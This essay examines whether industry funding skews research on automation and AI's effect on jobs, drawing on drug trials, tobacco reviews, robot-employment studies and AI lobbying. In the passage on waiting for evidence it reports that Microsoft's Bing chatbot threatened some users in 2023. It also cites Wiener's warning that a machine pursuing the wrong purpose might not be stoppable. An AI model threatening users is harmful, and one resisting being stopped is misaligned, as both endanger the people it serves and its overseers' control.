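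Some of this may be less unwelcome to Anthropic than it looks. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would suit it, according to eWeek. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company, so a warning about AI in general can help it. The experiment with engineers is harder to explain that way, because employers buy AI coding tools to make engineers faster.

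Anthropic does not publish everything either. According to Saunders, the results of an internal employee survey leaked in April 2026.

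## Whether sponsored studies reach different results

To find out whether company money shifts the evidence as a whole, researchers compare many studies of one question and check whether the sponsored ones favor the sponsor more often than the rest. Insiders can't show this, because their accounts cover particular cases, such as a shelved project or a softened sentence. Medical researchers have made these comparisons since the 1990s. Studies of automation and jobs are fewer and rarely ask quite the same question, so the medical results are mainly a guide to what to look for.

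### How to measure a funding effect

A researcher collects every study she can find on a narrow question, such as whether warehouses that install robots end up employing fewer people, and records who paid for each. She then judges whether each result favours robot makers, preferably without seeing the sponsor's name, and compares the share of favourable results across funding sources.

Suppose a reviewer finds 100 studies of robots' effect on jobs. Robot makers paid for 40 of them, and 30 of those (75%) found no loss of jobs. Of the 60 independent studies, 30 (50%) found no loss. The risk ratio is one share divided by the other, 0.75 ÷ 0.50 = 1.5, so sponsored studies were one and a half times as likely to find no loss. The odds ratio divides the odds of finding no loss in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are 30 to 10, or 3, for sponsored studies and 30 to 30, or 1, for independent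 studies, so the odds ratio is 3.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio differ more when most results are favourable. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

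Each ratio comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, chance could explain the gap. Automation researchers would soon run into this problem, because they would need about 58 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one in the warehouse example.

A difference between the results of sponsored and independent studies could also have more than one cause. Robot makers might have pressed researchers for good news, or they might have paid only for studies of warehouses they knew were growing.

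### Drug trials

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medicine suits this method because most trials declare their funding and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to pool. The most thorough comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

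Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found a benefit, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

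Sponsored studies also showed less agreement between their results and conclusions, so some of the favourable tilt came from how people described the numbers. OpenAI's global affairs department did something similar on a small scale when it softened Richmond's wording about declining employment.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the gap. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggested that companies test their drugs against unsuitable alternatives and that unfavourable trials go unpublished. A trial can pass the standard checks and still compare a full dose of the sponsor's drug with a weak dose of a competing one.

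Trials comparing cholesterol drugs give strong reason to suspect that sponsorship affects results. According to *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, the odds that a trial favoured the drug under test were about 20 times as high when that drug's maker had paid for it. Two rival drugs can't each be better than the other, so some of these trials must have misled doctors. The sample of trials was small, and the confidence interval runs from about 4 to 93.

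Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers early laboratory work on statins, in which the independent studies found an effect almost three times as large. The evidence is thin, since only three of the 49 studies had purely industrial funding. The result makes sense, though, because a company loses money if overly hopeful early results lead it to pay for expensive human trials. For the same reason, an AI company may be more candid in its private forecasts of which customers will cut staff than in its white papers.

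### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, found a far larger gap in 1998. They collected 106 review articles, which summarise existing research, on whether second-hand smoke harms health. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. The figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for other features of the articles. The risk ratio is about 7. The probability can't be 88 times higher, because the rate among authors without ties was 13%, and 88 times that is more than 1,000%.

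| Comparison | Favourable, sponsored | Favourable, others | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented warehouse studies | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Most-cited trials, industry-only against mixed funding | 92% | 80% | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| Reviews of passive smoking | 94% | 13% | 7 | 94, or 88 after adjustment |

Even a risk ratio of 7 for reviews of passive smoking is far above the 1.27 for drug trials. Part of the difference comes from how often independent studies are favourable. If 60% of independent drug studies are favourable, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.67 even when every sponsored study is favourable. Only 13% of independent reviews found passive smoking harmless, so the ratio could reach 7.5, and the tobacco industry's reviews came close to that.

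The kind of work matters too, because a trial follows a protocol and regulators inspect many trials, whereas someone writing a review chooses which studies to include and how much to trust each one. Few of the 106 reviews had followed a systematic method. Drug companies also often have less to fear from an honest test, since many drugs work. Tobacco smoke harms the people who breathe it, and by the 1980s a tobacco company could expect an honest test to show that.

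Tobacco companies also chose which scientists to fund. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on millions of internal documents released through lawsuits, including a 1988 plan for teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive". That year, three companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Outside scientists reviewed $11.2 million worth of its projects, 70% of which concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved another $4 million themselves, and almost two-thirds of those projects concerned tobacco smoke, the subject the companies cared about most.

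No such documents exist for robots or AI, and AI companies fund some people who have published results awkward for the industry. But Bero's account is a reason to ask who approves each grant and whether grants on sensitive topics are approved separately.

Much of the writing on automation and jobs resembles the tobacco reviews more than the drug trials, because authors choose which jobs to count, which years to cover, and what alternative to compare against. That freedom would allow a large funding effect if sponsors wanted one.

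### Counting the jobs that robots create

The robot industry's best-known evidence on employment came from Metra Martech, a London consultancy. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers, commissioned it in 2009 to study how industrial robots affect jobs, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The consultants reported in 2011 and updated the study in 2013. Gorle and Clive (2013), in *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment*, estimated that robots had created 8 to 10 million jobs worldwide by 2008.

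They began with the roughly 300,000 people who make and operate robots. Then they estimated what proportion of jobs in each industry that uses robots "would not be there if robots were not used". For the car industry, they put this at 10% to 15% of 10 to 12 million jobs, which they rounded to between 1 and 1.5 million. Finally, they added 3 to 5 million "downstream" jobs, mostly in distributing and selling phones, games consoles and other electronics that factories could not make in such quantities by hand.

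Gorle and Clive called the proportions "the controversial column", admitted that no agreed statistics existed, and said they had discussed the estimates with a panel of robotics experts. Some people they spoke to wanted to include much of the car trade's sales staff, which would have raised the estimates, but the consultants refused because dealerships existed before robots.

Their total is still too high by their own figures. At least half of the jobs in one category, those in industries that would be uncompetitive without robots, are also counted in other categories. Without that overlap, the low estimates add up to about 6.5 million jobs rather than 8 million.

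A larger problem is that the total does not subtract workers whom robots replaced. It also counts everyone who sells phones as someone who would otherwise have had no job, although many of them would have been selling something else. The study's title presents this count of jobs connected with robots as an effect of robots.

Suppose a car plant with 1,000 workers buys robots, cuts 60 jobs and stays open. By Metra Martech's method, 10% to 15% of the remaining 940 jobs depend on robots, so robots have "created" 94 to 141 jobs. An economist who compares the town with similar towns whose plants bought no robots would find a loss of 60 jobs, and perhaps a few more in the shops where those workers spent their wages. The two methods give opposite results for the same plant, though neither involves a counting error.

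The consultants' method would be closer to the truth if the plant would have closed without the robots, because the robots would then have saved all 940 jobs. To find out, Metra Martech would have had to look at what happened to plants that didn't buy robots, but it asked robotics experts instead.

In February 2013 the IFR publicized the study with an easily remembered figure of "more than two million" new jobs (*IFR says robots will create more than two million jobs*, 2013). This roughly matches the consultants' forecasts for 2012 to 2020, which total between 1.9 and 3.5 million. The IFR conceded that robots might reduce certain jobs but gave no number for them.

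### What independent economists found about robots

In *Robots at Work* (2018), the academics Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used data from 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to compare industries that added more robots with those that added fewer. They found that robots raised productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year and had no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

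Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Some areas had many jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, and others had few. In a 2020 paper they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment comes to about 3.3 jobs per robot. This figure allows for gains elsewhere, such as cheaper cars for buyers in every state. They estimated those gains with a model because comparing regions can't measure them directly.

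Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues used a similar regional method for Germany and found a milder effect. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up the loss. So independent economists disagree about how robots affect total employment, and some of their results would suit a robot maker.

In May 2020 the International Federation of Robotics responded to Acemoglu by name, arguing that recent experience "proves the opposite" of the conclusions drawn from his older data. It said that employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, grew by 22% between 2013 and 2018, from 824,400 to 1,005,000 jobs, while the number of robots in the world rose by about 65%.

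The complaint about old data is fair, because the robots of 2018 could do things that those of 1990 could not. But the IFR's reply does not test his claim. It compares a worldwide count of robots with an American count of jobs, in a period when car sales were recovering from a deep recession. Car makers and their suppliers had employed about 1.3 million Americans in 2000. To learn how robots affected jobs, the IFR would have had to compare car plants that added many robots with plants that added few.

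The Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group that grew out of the Robot Institute of America, made a similar argument in a 2017 paper. It compared the almost 137,000 robots shipped to American customers between 2010 and 2016 with a gain of 894,000 manufacturing jobs. But 2010 was the bottom of a slump in which American factories had lost more than two million jobs in two years. The group chose years that favoured its case by starting at the end of a slump, as the National Association of Manufacturers had done in 1954 by skipping over one.

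Gorle and Clive's table shows that such pairings of robot and job figures prove little. Between 2000 and 2011 the United States went from 52 to 135 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and lost 4.7 million of its 16.4 million manufacturing jobs. South Korea went from 107 to 347 robots per 10,000 and lost no manufacturing jobs. Critics of automation and trade groups could each find figures in the table to support their case.

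| Study | Who paid or published | Method | Finding on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorle and Clive, 2013 | IFR | Count of jobs linked to robots | 8 to 10 million created by 2008 |
| Association for Advancing Automation, 2017 | Trade group | National totals over time | Robots and factory jobs rose together |
| International Federation of Robotics, 2020 | Trade group | One industry over time | Car jobs up 22% |
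| Graetz and Michaels, 2018 | Academics | Industries in 17 countries | No significant change in total |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020 | Academics | American regions | About 3.3 jobs lost per robot |
| Dauth and colleagues, 2021 | Academics | German regions | Factory losses offset by services |

All three sponsored studies are favourable, and so are two of the three independent ones if "no overall loss" counts as favourable. The resulting risk ratio of 1.5 is meaningless for six studies picked because they are well known. The difference in method is more informative. All of the independent studies made some comparison between similar places or firms with more and fewer robots, and none of the sponsored ones did.

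Readers who know who sponsored a study can discount its results, but they may not notice which comparisons it left out. In its position paper *The Impact of Robots on Employment*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade group, says that "all the experts cited" call for better skills, but the IFR chose which experts to cite. It then asks governments to invest in robotics research.

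Graetz and Michaels, and Acemoglu and Restrepo, both took their robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics. Because the federation published figures by country and industry, outsiders could combine them with employment records and reach a conclusion that its members disliked.

### Sponsorship in AI research generally

Studies of sponsorship across AI research as a whole have measured how much attention papers receive and what subjects they cover, but not whether their findings favour the sponsor. The largest recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025), used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry money supported 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

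Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The share of citations that went to other industry-funded work was only about 2% higher in industry-funded papers, so the "insularity" in the study's title is real but small.

Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound, because authors don't always acknowledge support. They cite another study in which 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. That study covered only papers on this topic and counted personal ties as well as grants, so its figure isn't comparable to theirs. Still, sorting studies by their acknowledgements alone would classify many papers by authors with industry ties as independent, which would shrink the measured funding effect.

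Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, separated some of the reasons why papers with company backing are cited more. Papers at top AI conferences received an average of 115 citations with corporate involvement and 38 without it. For 3,965 researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, Yue then compared the papers each had written with their university team and with their company team.

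Corporate involvement raised the same person's citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method, after adjusting for differences between fields. If that range applied to the raw figures, 38 citations would become 43 to 55, far fewer than 115. Most of the gap therefore reflects whom companies hire. Yue attributes the rest to resources such as computing power and private datasets, because the effect was stronger at firms that published more.

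His finding on research topics bears more closely on public expectations. The same researchers worked more on computer science, engineering and language processing when they wrote with a company, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. This agenda-setting shifted the field's attention towards what companies can sell, and it required no falsified results. The work written with companies was also better cited.

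Yue's design would also work for studying economists. Several now hold university posts while they work for AI companies, and in a few years a researcher could compare what each wrote with a company team and without one on wages or bargaining. There would be far fewer than 3,965 economists to study, so the comparison would have to rely on close reading.

### Company and independent findings on AI and jobs

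Outside economists should have seen a wave of job losses if AI companies' economists were hiding one, but by and large they have not. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, working with Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT appeared than it had in the early years of the internet. Some of that change began before ChatGPT, so it could not all be due to ChatGPT. They also found no sign that changes in employment or unemployment were related to exposure to AI.

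Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish records that link individual workers to their employers and pay. In the first version of their study, from 2025, they ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours among workers in 11 exposed occupations. Anthropic's economists reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 using an American household survey.

Outside studies have found worse outcomes for young workers. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in records from ADP, a large payroll company, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found from CVs and job advertisements that firms adopting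 generative AI were employing fewer juniors, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more.

Anthropic's own study found a 14% fall in young people's job starts. Its closeness to the 13% figure is partly luck, because the 13% measures headcount rather than new starts. But Anthropic's study and its interviews with customers agree with the outside research on the general pattern of little visible unemployment and weaker hiring of young people.

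Sponsored and independent research differ more over causes and emphasis than over findings. The Stanford economists treated the fall in employment among young workers as an early effect of AI, while Anthropic's Peter McCrory blamed much of it on a slowdown in hiring that began in 2022. His view is reasonable, and some independent economists share it, but it also suits a company that sells AI better than the Stanford explanation does. Until hiring recovers, the same data can support either explanation.

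Outside researchers have sometimes asked different questions from the AI companies, whose reports rank jobs by what the software can do. Early in 2026 Brookings published a study by Sam Manning and colleagues of how well workers could cope with losing a job to AI, given their savings, age, transferable skills and local job openings. Of about 37 million workers in the most exposed quarter, some 26 million were fairly well placed to cope, while about 6 million, most of them women in clerical work, had little to fall back on.

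The published results on AI and jobs show no clear funding effect, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because much of the agreement rests on shared measurements. The Yale, Stanford and Brookings studies all used exposure scores from OpenAI's 2023 paper, which Manning co-wrote, or a version of those scores. Yale and Stanford also used Anthropic's usage data to separate automation from augmentation.

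A flaw in these scores would mislead company and university economists in the same direction. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by 2 percentage points among exposed workers and not at all among others, but the scores put 30% of each group in the wrong one. Unemployment would rise by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points in the group labelled exposed and by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points in the group labelled unexposed. The measured gap would be 0.8 points, less than half the true one and below the change of about one point that Anthropic's test could detect. Both sets of economists would wrongly conclude that AI had not raised unemployment.

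By the same arithmetic, a true rise of 5 points would leave a measured gap of 2 points, which either group would notice. No AI company controls the government surveys, the ADP payrolls or the Danish registers, so the companies can't be concealing a very large effect on unemployment. Both they and independent researchers could still be missing a modest one.

Only the sellers know how many customer service calls their agents have taken over, or which clients cancelled a contract with an outsourcing firm soon after buying an agent. Agreement on unemployment rates does not help answer these questions. However, the Stanford economists used Anthropic's public index to show that young workers' losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks, an unwelcome finding for Anthropic. When a seller releases its data in full, as with the IFR's robot counts, researchers can use the data against it.

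Independent research has biases too. The tobacco industry argued that reviews of published work exaggerate harm because journals prefer striking results. Bero rejects this claim in the case of passive smoking, since about 20% of the peer-reviewed articles reported no statistically significant effect. But she and a colleague also found that studies without a significant effect took about two years longer to be published. Research on AI and jobs is so new that a similar delay could by itself make the first independent papers lean towards alarm.

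### Proposed safeguards

Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the most detailed proposals, starting with rules that journals could enforce immediately. Companies' research on people would need approval from an independent ethics board, as university research does, a requirement journals now often waive. If companies also had to register studies in advance, outsiders could see how many go unpublished. Authors, reviewers and editors would have to declare past funding and special access to data as well as cash, and journals could retract papers or drop reviewers if they didn't. A shared database would record each person's declarations.

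Advance registration has worked poorly when the company controls the setting. Meta and a group of academics registered their studies of the 2020 American election in advance, and one of the studies listed three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures during the study that reduced how much harmful content users saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters on a factory only while inspectors measure its pollution. Meta had good reason to limit harmful content around an election, but readers of the published results needed to know about these measures.

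Drug trials have had disclosure and registration for years, but sponsorship is still associated with different results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* found that the most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022 favoured the sponsor more often when industry paid for everything. Of the 409 trials, 359 had made the full protocol available and 336 the statistical plan, but only five had openly shared their data. This suggests that sponsors will accept rules about describing their work more readily than rules about letting others redo it.

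For research on AI and jobs, access to data would probably help most. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want secure "clean rooms" like those that hold American census records, where researchers can analyse sensitive data but not take copies away. An independent board would decide who gets in. OpenAI's research exchange already offers something similar, but OpenAI picks the researchers. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for compulsory access to the largest online platforms' data, but it was not written for workplace software and would probably not cover a call centre's AI agent.

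They also suggest that governments could require companies to release internal research after a set period, but acknowledge the risk that companies would stop doing studies whose results might hurt them. A lighter rule would require companies to disclose only what they had studied, not what they found. That would settle much of the argument over OpenAI's economists, but a company could still avoid trouble by not doing the study.

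Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose some remedies that cost companies nothing, such as having journalists routinely check whether the scientists they quote have taken industry money and having governments fund more independent research. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while American federal grants for studying misinformation came to $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's spending went on building products, so the comparison overstates the imbalance, but the imbalance clearly favors industry.

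The most ambitious proposal is an international panel on information technology, modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would publish regular summaries of the evidence and press companies for data. Its members would have to declare their ties to industry, which would be awkward for AI and jobs because many of the economists best qualified to serve have advised an AI company, taken its grants or worked there on leave. The panel would lose much of the expertise it needed if it excluded them all, but it would have to persuade the public that it was independent if it admitted them.

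## Interviews and consultation responses in the AI safety debate

Safety rules affect how fast AI companies can release the systems that take over people's work, and how much the companies must disclose about them. Much of the industry's influence on these rules happens in private meetings, so researchers can't measure it the way they measure a funding effect in drug trials. Instead they have interviewed people who follow the lobbying, counted the evidence in letters to regulators and read companies' statements closely.

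### Seventeen interviews about capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public.

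The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Tell officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund laboratories and lend them computing power |
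| Information management | 9 | Publicise good uses and withhold details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Present their own engineers as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence news coverage |

These counts show which channels experts thought of when prompted with a list, not how well each channel works. They also date from early 2024, when experts in only four interviews treated donations as important. Another expert expected donations to become important, and the industry's donors have since given heavily to political groups.

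Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, though they did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. One described companies trying to move legal duties from the firms that develop AI to the firms that use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this. In its mathematical model, a developer builds a general system and a specialist firm adapts it, for instance for hospitals. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard, while suitable standards for both firms make it safer.

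One interviewee complained that companies' favourite measures of ethical AI, such as the diversity of people in generated images, draw attention away from the labour market. But when Wei and colleagues asked what regulation should achieve, harm prevention came up in 15 interviews and economic security in only one. Some of the experts may have counted job loss as a harm, but people who worry about industry setting the agenda rarely brought up work themselves.

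In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture using news articles about large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens AI companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are easier to check than anonymous interviews, but they record only the influence that reporters noticed.

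### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule, and they often ask for information earlier. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal rules and requests concerning AI. They discarded more than 10,000 that were under two pages long, along with duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a test, it found 81% to 90% of the citations that people had marked by hand.

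Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organisation, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. The table shows how many sources a comment of typical length would contain, based on the study's estimates.

| Who wrote the comment | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
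| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a way to capture regulators through information.

That conclusion is reasonable for published evidence, but a company's real advantage is its unpublished evidence. If an AI company writes that its internal tests found no danger, the claim doesn't count as a citation in the study, though the regulator may take it very seriously. Companies also speak through their trade associations, which cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study does not show what regulators did with any of this, since many of the 40 requests have not yet led to a rule.

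Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses most often promote their own research, and report that 64% of the staff-written papers businesses cited had not been peer reviewed. However, these unreviewed papers made up a smaller share of all the works businesses cited (75 of 748, or 10%) than the equivalent papers did for universities (178 of 1,146, or 16%). More than half of all citations to a commenter's own work came from 38 commenters, ten of them businesses.

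### Too rigorous to need a law, too young for one

AI companies have also told lawmakers that the science of AI safety isn't ready to support detailed rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) collects examples. In 2023, OpenAI called the evaluation of AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help it mature. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about a California safety bill and cited how new the science was as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

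Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same tests to govern themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic has said that its evaluations supply "strong evidence" of a model's skill. Yew and Judge argue that the claim that tests are rigorous and the claim that better tests are needed support each other, because the first makes voluntary promises look sufficient and the second gives governments a reason to fund research and put off binding rules.

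Google told European lawmakers that they should prioritize techniques that keep personal data hidden, and that this would make it hard for companies to show regulators their training data. These techniques protect people's privacy, but they also protect the company from inspection.

In another example, companies promote methods in which one AI system checks another for harmful output, so that people no longer have to rate every answer. Yew and Judge think praising safety without humans hides the many people, often employed by contractors, who still prepare and assess the data. It also makes it harder to say who is responsible when a check fails.

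Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety methods are useless. However, their evidence consists of statements they chose to illustrate a theory, and they did not count how often companies argue this way or how often independent scientists call the field immature. Companies can also hold both positions honestly. A test may be good enough to make a careful company add safeguards but too unreliable to justify a fine, because a false alarm does much more harm when it leads to a fine. That is a defence against laws that punish a company for its test results, but not against a law that only requires the company to run the tests and publish the results.

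### Whether to wait for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, base their argument on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a company can do, for example by banning a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how the company does it, for example by requiring an ingredient label. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information.

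Some argue that a government waiting for evidence will receive a biased selection, partly because companies disclose what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also easier to study than others, and researchers can find a model's openly racist statements much more easily than its subtler associations. There is no data on new kinds of disaster until they happen. Companies also employ or fund many of the people who do the research, and lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers because an opponent could use the document in court.

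Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registration of the most powerful models, outside assessments, reports of serious incidents and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had adopted 14 of these at least in part by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

Many people who ask for more evidence have no product to protect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for rules rooted in "science and fact" when he vetoed the California bill that Amodei had written about. Others, such as Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, do have a stake. Casado wants new rules only once researchers understand what risks AI adds to those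 of existing software.

The practical case for waiting is that a law aimed at the wrong danger is costly to obey and slow to repeal. Dickinson adds that legislators in a hurry, aware of how little they understand, turn to the dominant companies for expertise. A company with better information than the government can therefore benefit whether lawmakers wait or act. Process rules partly answer this objection because they require less expertise, but companies still write their own risk assessments, so the measures that bring in outsiders matter most.

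Academics on the two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others that asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. The same article favoured a registry and incident reporting, though it didn't say what regulators should do about them. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group wrote in Science that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues thanked Bommasani for discussions of their paper. They also found that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the original article did not list, among them the head of AI research at Meta. The article should have disclosed these affiliations, but they don't make its argument wrong.

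The paper's weakest passage is a guessing game that puts recent statements about AI beside old ones about tobacco and climate change, without naming the speakers. The statements do sound alike, but a call for more evidence is wrong only if enough evidence already exists. By 1965 doctors had many studies linking cigarettes to cancer, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

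The argument is stronger for jobs, because the sellers already have the evidence. A process rule could require a company that sells AI agents to report how many customer calls the agents answer each year and in which industries. Legislators could reasonably want those figures before voting on a substantive rule, such as a tax on the agents.

### Opposite accusations

Some critics say AI companies play down the dangers to avoid regulation. Others say the companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, to win rules that only large firms can meet, or to keep attention off harms to workers.

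The history of California's SB 1047 supports critics who accuse companies of avoiding regulation. The bill would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 but opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the bill's demands as baseline documentation and review for a very narrow class of models. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

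A few sellers were more favorable to regulation. Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing such a plan. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with both that motive and sincere concern. Support for a law that required something expensive the company did not already do would be clearer evidence of sincerity.

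The idea that companies want rules only they can meet has less support. Only three of the 17 interviews discussed using AI policy against competitors, and one expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, calls the technology industry "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Both California measures exempted small developers. Those who complain of capture can also benefit from the accusation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who make it, and cite the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, among their examples.

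It is harder to test whether warnings are advertising, because a true warning can also help sell a product. But people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher of similar standing, has warned of them for years. Norbert Wiener, whom the National Association of Manufacturers quoted selectively in 1954, gave his warning in 1960, before any company had such a machine to advertise. He wrote that people might be unable to stop a machine in time if it pursued the wrong purpose.

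The companies did not invent the fear, but they can choose which independent experts to quote, since Narayanan and Kapoor are as independent as Bengio.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations dominate talk of AI safety, and that this talk can give a "veneer of safety" to systems that exploit people. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty, argues that safety efforts concentrate on harmful content, manipulation, and cyber and biological threats, and neglect AI's effects on livelihoods and inequality. The paper calls for safety policy to include support for workers in transition and payment for people whose work companies use to train AI.

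SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with catastrophes and did not address job loss, but there is little evidence that companies created this gap on purpose. Amodei has probably done more than any other executive to publicise both catastrophe and unemployment, which does not fit an effort to keep people from thinking about jobs. Lawmakers may also have left employment out because other laws and committees cover it. Counting how often companies and other commenters mention employment and catastrophe in Tran and colleagues' collection of comments could help settle the question.

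### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on November 30, 2026, proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

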